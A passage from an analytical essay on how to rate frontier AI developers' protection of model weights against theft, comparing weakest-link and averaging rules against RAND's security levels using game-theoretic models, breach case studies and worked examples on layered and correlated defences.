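| On the easiest until all three match | $40,000, $40,000, $40,000 | $70,000 |

The last row shows the optimal defence. Azaiez and Bier prove that the defender should raise the cost of attacking the most attractive component until it is only as attractive as the next, then raise the cost for both together, and so on until the money runs out. If the chances of success differ, the most attractive component is the one with the lowest attack cost divided by chance of success. This is the strongest argument for closing the worst gap first, although the attacker's expected cost depends on all three routes, not only the easiest.

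In the parallel case, the attacker must break every barrier. If all the barriers cost the same to attack, the defender should first strengthen the one that is already the most robust, because the attacker tries that one first to avoid wasting money on the others. This result assumes that the defender measures success by the attacker's expected cost. A defender who cared about the chance of a theft might choose differently.

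The proofs also assume that a dollar buys the same increase in attack cost everywhere. If it doesn't, a cheap fix to a moderately attractive route can deserve priority over an expensive fix to the most attractive one. Azaiez and Bier add that some attacks, such as computer attacks, may cost the attacker almost nothing, and that defences against them may be better modelled as lowering their chance of success. How quickly spending lowers that chance also affects how much to spend. Grossklags and colleagues note that Gordon and Loeb, and separately Hausken, studied this question for a single organisation.

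Another family of models limits both sides' budgets. In a Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel first described in 1921, two players divide their resources across several simultaneous contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. The General Lotto game is an easier version where each player has to stay within budget only on average. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys both games, including a version with a weakest-link objective, where the defender must win every contest and the attacker needs only one.

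With a defence budget X, an attack budget Y and n vulnerabilities, let α = nY/X. The defender's chance of keeping the system secure is

- 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1
- 1/(2α) if α is above 1

The defender would have the same chance with a single vulnerability and an attacker n times as rich. In equilibrium, the defender puts the same randomly chosen amount on every vulnerability, and the attacker puts everything on one vulnerability picked at random.

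If the score is the share of contests won, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget expects to win 95% of them, however many there are. The defender's chance of winning every contest, however, depends heavily on the number of contests.

| Vulnerabilities | Expected share of contests won | Chance of winning every contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% |
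| 20 | 95% | 25% |

The two columns come from different games, because an attacker who wants to win as many contests as possible spreads its resources, while one who needs a single breach concentrates them. Still, the average can be high while the chance of stopping a theft is low. To keep that chance at 95% with 20 vulnerabilities, the defender would need 200 times the attacker's budget.

Randomising makes sense for patrols, but security controls mostly stay in place. If the defender divides its budget X equally and permanently among n vulnerabilities, and the attacker can see this, the attacker wins whenever its budget Y is greater than X/n. A defender with ten times the attacker's budget is then safe with ten vulnerabilities but certain to lose with eleven. Real defences don't fail so abruptly, but they also become weaker as the number of vulnerabilities grows.

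Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, add defences that work against more than one type of attack. In their two-attack example, the attacker has a budget of 3 for the first type and 1 for the second. The defender has a specialist resource that works only against the first type and a flexible resource that is fully effective against the second and 80% effective against the first. Suppose the defender has 2 units of the specialist resource and 6 of the flexible one. If the defender can use the flexible resource only against the second type, their formula gives a 30% chance of keeping the system secure. If the defender can use it against either type, the best choice is to use about half against the first, which raises the chance to 49%.

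For model weights, this suggests that a control that hinders many kinds of attack, such as an isolated network, is worth more than one that hinders only one, even though each may be a single line on a checklist. It also means that two developers with the same number of gaps can have very different chances of stopping a theft.

### Waiting to see which link fails

A defender who doesn't know which link is weakest could pay to protect everything or wait for an attack to reveal the weakest link. Böhme and Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010) shows that waiting can be rational. In each round of the model, the defender decides which of n threats to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack that remains open, if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, while the defender has only estimates. The parameter σ controls the error in those estimates.

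Their main example has an asset worth $1 million, 25 threats and a loss of $25,000 per successful attack. They compare a static defender, who can invest only at the start, with a dynamic one, who can add defences after seeing attacks.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Static: defences | Static: rounds with an attack | Dynamic: initial defences | Dynamic: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
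| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At σ = 1, the dynamic defender starts with fewer defences and suffers more attacks than the static defender, but gets a better return on its security spending (53% versus 31%) because it wastes less on threats that never materialise. When uncertainty is high, the static defender doesn't defend at all because it can't tell which defences are worth buying.

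Bank card fraud follows a similar pattern. After UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the card present. Böhme and Moore say the banks failed to foresee how quickly this would happen. The banks could respond by securing the next weak link, because a fraudulent purchase costs a bank some money but leaves the card system running.

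A theft of model weights is different because the developer can't get the weights back. In the example, an attack costs the defender 2.5% of the asset's value, and the defender can use what it has learned to protect the rest. If the first successful attack takes everything, the defender learns too late to protect that asset.

In a simpler case, suppose there are ten routes to an asset and closing each one costs $10,000. Attackers would find three of the routes worthwhile, but the defender doesn't know which three. Closing all ten costs $100,000. Waiting for the attacks and then closing those three routes costs $30,000 plus the losses from three attacks, which is cheaper if each attack costs less than about $23,000. Now suppose the asset is a set of weights worth $1 million, and one theft loses all of that value. Closing all ten routes is then better than leaving them all open if the chance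 of an attack is above 10%.

Closing only half the routes also does little in this example. If the developer closes five routes at random, there is still a 92% chance that at least one of the three worthwhile routes is open. Closing the other five reduces this to zero. The first five closures reduce the risk by only 8 percentage points, although they raise the share of routes closed from 0% to 50%.

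Waiting for an attack has some value for a developer that trains one model after another, because a theft can reveal how to protect the next model. But there are less damaging ways to learn, such as failed attacks, thefts from other companies, and penetration tests, which RAND requires from SL2 upward. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds such an option to the iterated weakest-link model by letting the defender invest early, which reduces its uncertainty about vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's costs. When a single theft is irreversible, this kind of spending is a much better substitute for full protection than waiting.

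Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses. They warn that a company's sensible decision to save on security may harm others, and that governments may need to intervene. The warning also applies to model weights, since much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company.

### From separate agents to one developer's controls

These models can't be applied directly to scoring a checklist. Varian's weakest-link game takes the minimum of agents' efforts, which all have the same units, while a checklist mixes screen locks with background checks and records each only as met or unmet. A missing control is a weakest link only if its absence opens a route to the weights, and even then other barriers on that route may stop the thief. The attacker models are about routes, so applying them requires knowing which controls protect which routes.

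The incentive problems do carry over, because controls depend on people. The personnel department runs background checks, the office IT team manages laptops, and researchers put up with slower access to the weights. Each group bears the burden of its own controls, while the whole company benefits. Managers can act as the planner in the models and order everyone to comply, but they can't observe all the effort that goes into a control.

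*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. This could plausibly happen under RAND's SL3 rule that two people must approve sensitive code. Suppose a lone reviewer would catch 90% of malicious changes, but two reviewers each rely on the other and catch only 60%. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%, so the developer has become less secure by meeting the control. Neither a weakest-link rating nor an average would reveal this, because an assessor would mark the control as met under either method.

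### What developers gain under each rating rule

If customers, investors or regulators pay attention to a rating, developers have a reason to improve it at the lowest cost. Developer B in the earlier comparison meets every SL1 control but misses one of 30 at SL2, two of 30 at SL3 and ten of 20 at SL4. Suppose the missing SL2 control would cost $5 million, the missing SL3 controls $2 million each, and the missing SL4 controls $200,000 each. Controls at higher levels usually cost more, but banning phones near the weights, an SL4 control, probably costs less than rebuilding the tools that access the weights, which SL3 may require.

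If B is scored by the share of controls it meets, each control adds one percentage point, so B starts with the cheapest. For $2 million, it can add all ten SL4 controls and raise its share from 87% to 97%. Spending $5 million to close the SL2 gap would add only one point. But if that gap opens a route to the model weights, the $2 million may do little to stop a thief, much like spending the whole budget on the hardest route in the Azaiez and Bier example. Buying the cheapest controls first makes sense only if all the controls reduce the risk by about the same amount. Under a weighted sum, B would start with the controls that add the most to its score per dollar, so the outcome depends on whether the scoring weights reflect how much each control reduces the risk.

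Under the weakest-link rule, B gains nothing from the SL4 controls. Closing the SL2 gap for $5 million raises its rating from SL1 to SL2, and closing both SL3 gaps for another $4 million raises it to SL3. Closing only one of the SL3 gaps doesn't change the rating. If B has only $4 million, no purchase improves its rating, and it might as well spend the money elsewhere. The rule gives a developer a strong incentive to act when it is one cheap control short of the next level, but a developer with fifteen expensive gaps may not start.

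The rule also fails to penalise some kinds of neglect. While the SL2 gap remains open, B could drop all 67 of the higher-level controls it meets and keep its SL1 rating. It probably wouldn't, since it has its own reasons to avoid a theft, but the rating would give it no reason to keep those controls.

Developers can exploit a pass mark. If the mark is 95%, a developer can miss one control at each level, and it will choose the most expensive. B can reach SL3 by closing one SL3 gap for $2 million, and SL4 by adding nine SL4 controls for another $1.8 million. It gets an SL4 rating for $3.8 million without closing the $5 million gap at SL2. Under the highest-control rule, B already has SL4, so it has no reason to spend anything.

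Rules with partial compensation can also discourage B from fixing its basics. The geometric mean of the per-level shares penalises uneven scores, and B's lowest share is at SL4. One more SL4 control would raise B's score from 82.0% to 83.9%, while closing the SL2 gap would raise it only to 82.7%, at 25 times the cost.

The rating rule also affects teams inside the company. If managers reward everyone according to the share of controls met, a team that skips one of 100 controls lowers the company's score by only one point and bears only part of the lost reward, which is the total-effort problem. If the reward depends on the weakest-link rating, any one team can bring the rating down, so each has a reason to do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs. In a large company, teams may doubt that the others will, and the work can stall as it does in the game with 25 agents. Managers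 can reduce this doubt by having teams commit in sequence and by publishing which gaps remain.

An assessor can do something similar by publishing the number of unmet controls at each level next to the weakest-link rating. B would then get visible credit for closing one SL3 gap, and readers would notice if B dropped any of the 67 controls. The SL4 controls still wouldn't make up for the gap at SL2.

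## The case for rating by the worst unmet control

The argument for weakest-link scoring of weight security has five premises:

1. Several separate routes lead to the weights.
2. Strength on one route does not protect another.
3. A capable attacker finds the easiest route and takes it.
4. An unmet control marks an open route.
5. One successful theft is the whole loss.

If all five premises are true, a developer's rating should follow its worst unmet control. RAND states the first two in the closing remarks of its chapter on the security levels. The third and fifth resemble assumptions in the game-theoretic models. The fourth is the weakest, and without it the argument doesn't apply to checklists.

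### Separate routes

RAND observes that different kinds of attack "can often act as independent paths" to the weights. Its example is a developer that has comprehensive security but keeps a second, less secure copy of the weights elsewhere. A thief who takes the second copy avoids the defences around the first. RAND makes the same point about model extraction, in which an attacker infers the weights from many queries, and distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers. Both can go through the interface that customers use, so armed guards don't stop them.

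Developers can easily end up with extra copies of the weights. They may make a backup, or give a research team its own copy, and then fail to secure it properly. Training also leaves behind checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at earlier stages, and researchers forget to delete copies they meant to be temporary. RAND lists organisations that lost other kinds of data this way. A thief stole a laptop holding personal records on 17.5 million people from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups kept in a less secure environment. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen.

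RAND warns that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. This is advice about where to spend money, but it is also an objection to average scores, in which excellent software security can make up for an unlocked server room.

The word "often" in RAND's first remark is important, though, because some of RAND's 38 attack vectors are only one step towards the weights. Many experts think that an attacker who picks up a computer's stray electrical or radio signals could never collect a whole model that way. The attacker might learn the decryption key, but would still need the encrypted file.

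Separate routes can also share a barrier, in which case strength on one route protects the other. One of RAND's options for SL3 is a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes of output an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size, since a thief could store each weight less precisely or take only some of the weights. Copying a tenth of the model would still take more than 28 years. The cap works equally well against a bribed researcher, a researcher who fell for a phishing email and a hacker exploiting a secret software flaw, provided they all have to get the weights out through that server's connection. It is useless against someone who carries off the disks or finds a forgotten copy on another machine.

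Outside companies add more routes. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and restricted it to a small group of companies. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group reportedly combined that person's access with a guess about the model's location, based on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of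 its Mythos AI model*.

The group could use Mythos without authorisation, but none of these reports says that anyone copied its weights.

The case supports RAND's point about separate routes. If Anthropic's own systems were untouched, their strength didn't keep out people who came in through a vendor. The case is much weaker evidence for scoring by unmet controls, because the public accounts don't establish which control was missing, or whether any was. RAND asks developers to review their vendors' security at SL2, and at SL3 to use only vendors whose security matches their own. Both requirements could be met and a vendor's employee could still share a login.

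### Who finds the easiest route

Finding the easiest route takes time and information, and many attackers don't try. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, tries to explain why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, which would be surprising if attackers always found the weakest link. It argues that someone who attacks millions of people at once needs a method that is profitable on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. A user can therefore leave a gap open for years without being harmed by this kind of attacker.

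A frontier AI developer can't assume that attackers won't single it out, because there are few such companies and a model that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train justifies a long study of a single target. RAND's advice at each security level reflects how targeted the attacks are. Its SL1 attackers include people who try the same attack on everyone, and many SL2 attacks are also untargeted. At SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that an attacker may be an insider, may know of software flaws that defenders don't, or may have spent more time studying the system than the people who built it.

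So the premise is most accurate for the attackers at the top of RAND's scale and least accurate for those at the bottom. This counts against the weakest-link rule, which penalises gaps at the lowest levels most heavily. But a state agency can also use a gap at SL1, and it will look for one. An amateur can also get in without finding the easiest route, as long as a common one is open. RAND notes that standard testing toolkits let people with very little expertise probe a system for a wide range of known flaws.

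An insider, such as a disgruntled researcher, will probably use the access that comes with the job, even if an easier route exists elsewhere in the company. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping either costs about the same, although the measures against them only partly overlap. The SL3 list includes both sets. A developer that lacks only the insider measures might keep out every crime syndicate, but its weakest-link rating would be SL2, the same as that of a developer that lacks only the measures against crime syndicates.

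A thief may also be unaware of a gap. If nobody at the company remembers a stray copy of the weights, an outsider may not find it either. But AI is making searches cheaper, so developers can rely less on gaps going unnoticed. In *Failure got cheap*, Vauda summarises a simple model from a May 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. When that cost falls sharply, attackers can profit from targets they used to ignore.

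The same arithmetic applies to obscure routes into a single company. If a model is worth $10 million to a thief and a route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being open, checking that route is worth up to $10,000. A check that costs $50,000 isn't worthwhile, but one that costs $500 is, and so are hundreds of others like it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI can keep working on a weak spot after a human would have given up, and that it helps less experienced people carry out attacks. More attackers, including some in RAND's lower classes, are therefore becoming able to find and exploit the weakest control, as weakest-link scoring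 assumes.

### The cost of one theft

The essay *weakest link fallacy* objects that a properly designed system does not fail when its weakest link does. In one of its examples, criminals abuse a payment card, its number goes on a blacklist, and card readers refuse the card once they receive the update. The abuse continues briefly, but the damage is usually small.

This remedy suits the Mythos case well because the forum users depended on a service that Anthropic controlled, so Anthropic could find and cancel their access. A developer cannot cut off access to stolen weights, because they run on the thief's own machines.

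Even so, the harm from a theft of weights depends partly on how much is stolen and from which model. RAND suggests that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of specialised parts that can work without the others. It doubts that 1% would be of much use, though it warns that this could change. A developer that notices a slow theft early could therefore prevent most of the harm. Some models are also worse to lose than others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies keep internal versions without safeguards, and versions trained specifically for hacking.

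The premise is close enough to the truth for a complete copy of a developer's best model. The developer should then care about the chance that at least one route works, and the worst route doesn't always determine that chance. If an attacker tries ten independent routes, nine with a 1% chance of success each and one with a 50% chance, the overall risk is 54%. Halving the chance of success on all nine strong routes reduces the overall risk only to 52%, while halving it on the weak route reduces the overall risk to 31%. In this case, the developer would be right to follow a rating based on the worst route.

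But if each of the ten routes has a 10% chance of success, the overall risk is 65%, and closing one of them completely reduces it only to 61%. This developer's worst route is far less likely to succeed than the other developer's, so a rating based on the worst route would rank this developer as more secure, even though its weights are in more danger.

### When an unmet control opens a route

The 2024 breach of Change Healthcare, which handles medical claims and payments across the United States, is one of the clearest examples supporting the weakest-link argument. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told a House subcommittee that on 12 February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal for remote access to the company's desktops. The portal lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of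 identity in addition to a password. The criminals moved through the company's systems and copied data, and nine days after the break-in they encrypted the systems and demanded a ransom. Witty said the copied data could cover a substantial proportion of people in America.

RAND requires multifactor authentication at SL1 for every device and account with sensitive access. According to Witty, UnitedHealth repels more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. A score based on the share of attempts it repelled would have been almost perfect, however "attempt" is defined.

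UnitedHealth required multifactor authentication throughout the company, as Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reported, and Change's own experts had published articles urging healthcare companies to improve their security. The unprotected server was part of technology that UnitedHealth had acquired and was still upgrading, according to HealthExec's *Breached Change Healthcare server lacked multifactor authentication, UnitedHealth CEO admits*. An assessor who read the policy and tested a few servers could easily have marked the control as met, and the weakest-link rule would then have missed the gap too. RAND says the most important concern at SL2 is to leave no "blind spots", but a rating can reflect a blind spot only if the assessor finds it.

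This breach is limited evidence for rating by the worst unmet control. The intruders spent nine days inside the network before they revealed themselves, and other controls could have stopped them in that time. Investigations also follow breaches, so they leave out companies with an unprotected portal that nobody attacked. The breach therefore shows that one missing control can let intruders in, but not how often that happens.

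Many of RAND's controls could hardly have such an effect. The table compares five of them.

| Missing control | Level | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | SL1 | A stolen password may be enough to log in |
| Tracking of weight copies | SL2 | A badly protected copy may exist without the security team's knowledge |
| Visitor log | SL2 | No new way in, but investigators have less to go on afterwards |
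| Risk register, a list of the system's known security risks | SL3 | No new way in, but known problems may stay unfixed for longer |
| Honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when someone touches them | SL3 | One fewer alarm to avoid |

An unmanaged copy of the weights on a poorly secured server can be enough for an attacker to steal them, but a missing risk register alone is not. RAND reports that many experts believe honeypots don't work at all, yet a developer without them fails SL3.

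The weakest-link rule can also rate a developer lower for a less serious gap, because it ranks gaps by the level of the missing control. That level reflects the class of attacker the control is meant for, not how much damage follows if it is missing. A developer that meets every control up to SL3, except that it restricts visitors without logging them, would be rated SL1. A second developer might meet every SL1 and SL2 control, including visitor logging, but let its researchers read the full weights directly, which RAND forbids from SL3 up. It would be rated SL2, although any of those researchers could copy the model.

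### What an assessor can know

The best argument for rating by the worst unmet control is that assessors don't know which gaps are harmless. Anyone who excuses a missing control has to judge how much it matters, and even RAND's experts disagreed about which measures contribute most to security.

It is easy to judge whether a missing visitor log matters, but experts disagree about other controls. Some of RAND's experts called limits on the output of systems that can reach the weights an incredibly useful tool that barely affects legitimate work, while others said such limits are ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If a developer has no output limits and 200 people with access, an assessor could find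 respected experts who would excuse both gaps. The developer could find them too, and would have a strong incentive to do so. Rating by the worst unmet control avoids negotiation over which gaps to excuse.

This reply justifies caution, but it doesn't support the premise. If experts can't agree that a control contributes much, they can't be confident that its absence opens a route. But RAND found overwhelming agreement on the value of modern, well-implemented security infrastructure, which lets a security team monitor its systems and put other measures in place. An assessor could treat a gap in that infrastructure as more serious than a missing honeypot without settling every dispute.

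Uncertainty about individual gaps is also a reason to count them. If each unmet control independently has a 10% chance of marking an open route, the chance of at least one open route is 10% for a developer with one gap, 41% for a developer with five, and 65% for a developer with ten. All three can still have the same weakest-link rating.

A second reply is that paperwork helps a developer find the gaps that do matter. One of RAND's SL2 controls requires every device on the network to be visible and trackable, partly so that the security team can spot devices without multifactor authentication. The lack of such an inventory doesn't itself give attackers a way in, but a company that kept one carefully might have found a portal like Change Healthcare's before the criminals did. A risk register can help in the same way, though less, if somebody acts on what it lists.

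Missing paperwork is also usually easy to fix. A developer that loses a level because it has no visitor log can start one within days, so the strict rule does it little lasting harm. Some other controls with an indirect effect are harder to fix. At SL3, RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. A company of 2,000 with 90 security staff would fall ten short, and it is hard to name a route that this shortfall opens to an attacker.

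A more defensible rule would treat each unmet control as an open route until the developer shows what else would stop a thief there. The developer would then have to supply the information that the assessor lacks. For the visitor log, it could point to the cameras, guards and ID readers that RAND also requires at SL2. It would be much harder to show that there are no untracked copies of the weights, because the developer would have to search its network for them, and regular searches are one of the two ways to meet the missing control.

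## Defence in depth: when one gap is not decisive

Defence in depth means putting several barriers between an attacker and the target, so that a route is open only if every barrier on it fails. Someone who tricks an employee into revealing a password, for example, may still face an interface that doesn't release the weights and a connection too slow to carry them away. A developer that wants an assessor to excuse a missing control therefore has to name something else on the same route that would stop the thief.

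RAND lists defence in depth as a control, with two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It counts a layer as independent if the security team believes the layer would hold even after an attacker had completely undermined all the others. An output limit that runs as software on the server holding the weights would fail this test, because an attacker who took over the server could switch it off.

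The numbers rise with the attackers' supply of zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND expects SL3 attackers to have one occasionally, SL4 attackers to have many, and SL5 attackers to produce them at a high pace. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. RAND warns that modest defence in depth can work against an attacker with a few zero-days and fail against one with 50.

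### What three layers are worth

Suppose a developer meets every control up to SL4, except that it has three independent layers instead of the required four. The weakest-link rule puts it at SL3, and a count of controls gives it one miss at SL4. A developer with two layers but otherwise the same record would get the same result as the first developer under each rule.

Suppose that a crime syndicate (OC3) gets past any one layer 10% of the time, so two layers let through 1% of its attempts. More capable attackers beat each layer more often. RAND doubles the number of layers to four for a standard state operation (OC4) and to eight for a top-priority one (OC5), which would hold the risk at about 1% if OC4 beat each layer 32% of the time and OC5 56% of the time. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that layers fail independently.

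| Layers | OC3 gets through | OC4 gets through | OC5 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The third layer reduces the state agency's chance of success by about seven percentage points, and the fourth by only two more. A developer with three layers therefore has most of the protection against OC4 that four would provide, although its rating is still SL3.

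RAND calls for reviewers to test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security. This rule resembles weakest-link scoring, but it makes sense even for layered defences because a red team (testers who play the attacker) that only tried to steal the weights might be stopped by a working layer and never discover that the one behind it was broken.

Read literally, though, the rule fails a developer with three layers if one of them fails its test, even though the developer still has the two layers that SL3 requires. A developer that never built a third layer passes. It would make more sense to leave the failed layer out of the count and check whether enough remain.

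### Layers that fail together

Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently. An attempt gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the developer loses one layer, the figure rises to 1%.

A shared failure could also defeat every layer at once, for example if an attacker took over the account of an administrator who manages all three. If the chance of such a failure is 5%, the overall chance of getting through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, with three layers, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6.0%, with two.

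| Working layers | Independent failures only | With a 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 5.0% |

Losing the third layer multiplies the risk by ten if failures are independent, but by less than 1.2 if there is a 5% chance of a shared failure that defeats every layer. With that shared failure, adding five more layers lowers the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the chance of the shared failure lowers the risk with three layers to 2.6%. A developer with eight layers that one administrator can switch off may therefore be in more danger than a developer with three layers that have separate administrators.

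These figures are for a single attempt, and losing a layer matters more when a thief can keep trying. Suppose the shared failure is a permanent flaw, such as a master key that has already leaked, and 5% of developers have it. If a thief can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 14% with three layers and 65% with two. Repeated attempts don't make the permanent flaw more likely, but each one is another chance for the ordinary failures to let the thief through. Whether a thief gets 100 attempts depends on whether anybody notices the early ones.

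### Why independence is rare

Much of the evidence on shared failures comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at two American universities. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment.

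In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, compared with less than one expected under independence.

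About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so the cause wasn't a common teacher.

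Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the programs were short, that the result might not extend to other problems, and that using several versions could still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicts.

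The students all solved the same problem, while security layers such as a locked door and an encrypted disk do different jobs. The door and the disk should therefore have fewer failures in common than two of the students' programs. Two software monitors that watch the same traffic are closer to the experiment. Versions of a program written by AI may also fail together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions of a program now that language models have made them cheap. If one model writes them all, they may well repeat its mistakes.

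Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the mathematics of such failures to attacks. Suppose a developer has two detectors, A and B, which miss a share Q_A and Q_B of attacks on average. The chance that both miss the next attack is

Q_A × Q_B + cov

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss. The formula assumes that, for any specific attack, the two detectors' errors are independent. Even so, the errors are correlated overall if both detectors find the same attacks difficult.

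For example, suppose that half of all thefts are fast and half are slow, and that each detector misses 10% of thefts on average.

| What the detectors miss | Both miss, mixed thefts | Both miss, slow thefts only |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss 20% of slow thefts and no fast ones | 2% | 4% |
| Both miss 10% of each kind | 1% | 1% |
| A misses 20% of slow thefts, B misses 20% of fast ones | 0% | 0% |

The detectors have the same average miss rate in all three rows. The last column shows what happens when the thief learns about the blind spot and always steals slowly. Shared weaknesses are worse in security than in ordinary reliability because a thief can exploit them deliberately, whereas random program faults hit them only by chance.

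The last row is an example of what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, in which each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Such layers can stop more attacks than layers that fail independently. Alarms that look for surges in traffic miss a slow theft, and a second alarm of the same kind adds little, but a quota on total output limits how much a slow theft can take. Most proposals for diverse defences that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed were less ambitious and used different products in the hope that the same attack wouldn't work on all of them.

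The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on any network link between two sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's firmware doesn't expose the traffic. A weakness in a cryptographic method that both devices use could still expose it. The draft leaves open whether such long-distance links can ever be secure against the most capable states, even with several devices in series.

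More copies can also make matters worse. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. The extra servers help against physical attack, since attacking all 13 buildings takes about 13 times the effort of attacking one, but they help very little if every server has the same back door. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole system, each additional server gives the attacker another target. Copies of model weights are like this last case because a thief needs only one, although a second copy protects the developer against losing the weights in a fire.

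### What testing can show

An assessor can use RAND's separate tests of each layer to help estimate Q_A and Q_B, but not the covariance. In the example above, each detector would get the same score in all three rows. The assessor also has to test the layers together, or at least compare what each one misses. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each kind of attack, since an average over all attacks hides the overlap in what they miss.

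In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. Eight independent layers that each stopped 90% of attempts would let through one in 100 million, and no red team could make enough attempts to check that rate. A developer's claim to have eight independent layers therefore rests mainly on an argument about how the layers could fail together.

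People can also weaken layers by relying on each other, as in the earlier two-reviewer example. That example comes from a model by Cheng, which also gives the condition under which extra reviewers still help. Each person chooses how much effort to make, and more effort lowers their chance of missing an error. If each further halving of that chance takes more effort than the last, adding people makes the system safer. If each halving takes the same effort, everyone cuts back just enough to cancel the benefit, and if each takes less than the last, the system becomes less safe. This result is theoretical, and it would be hard to measure how much effort each halving takes in a real security team.

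RAND's strict testing rule probably helps here. If a team knows that reviewers will test its layer alone, and that a failure counts against the whole system, it has less reason to rely on the other layers.

### A limit meant to hold when the rest fails

The best reserve layer is one that works without anyone recognising the attack. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on outgoing data that is meant to work this way. Because the hardware enforces the limit, it should hold even if an attacker has got past the other measures unnoticed. Their draft keeps monitoring and traffic analysis as additional defences.

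The draft gives no single figure for the limit and tells developers to set it according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting total output over all connections to about 5% of the size of the weights per year, although it says the threshold needs more research. At that rate, copying all the weights would take 20 years, and copying a tenth of them, which RAND advises treating as potentially enough, would take two years. RAND's OC4 operation lasts one year, so it would copy a twentieth of the weights.

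The limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the draft requires other controls where it isn't. The draft also suggests ways to keep legitimate traffic small, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

A bandwidth limit also does nothing to stop someone from taking the hardware, even though it may be the strongest layer on every network route. Larger transfers leave on encrypted physical media, so a thief may target a disk in transit, which encryption and guards then have to protect.

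### Routes made of layers

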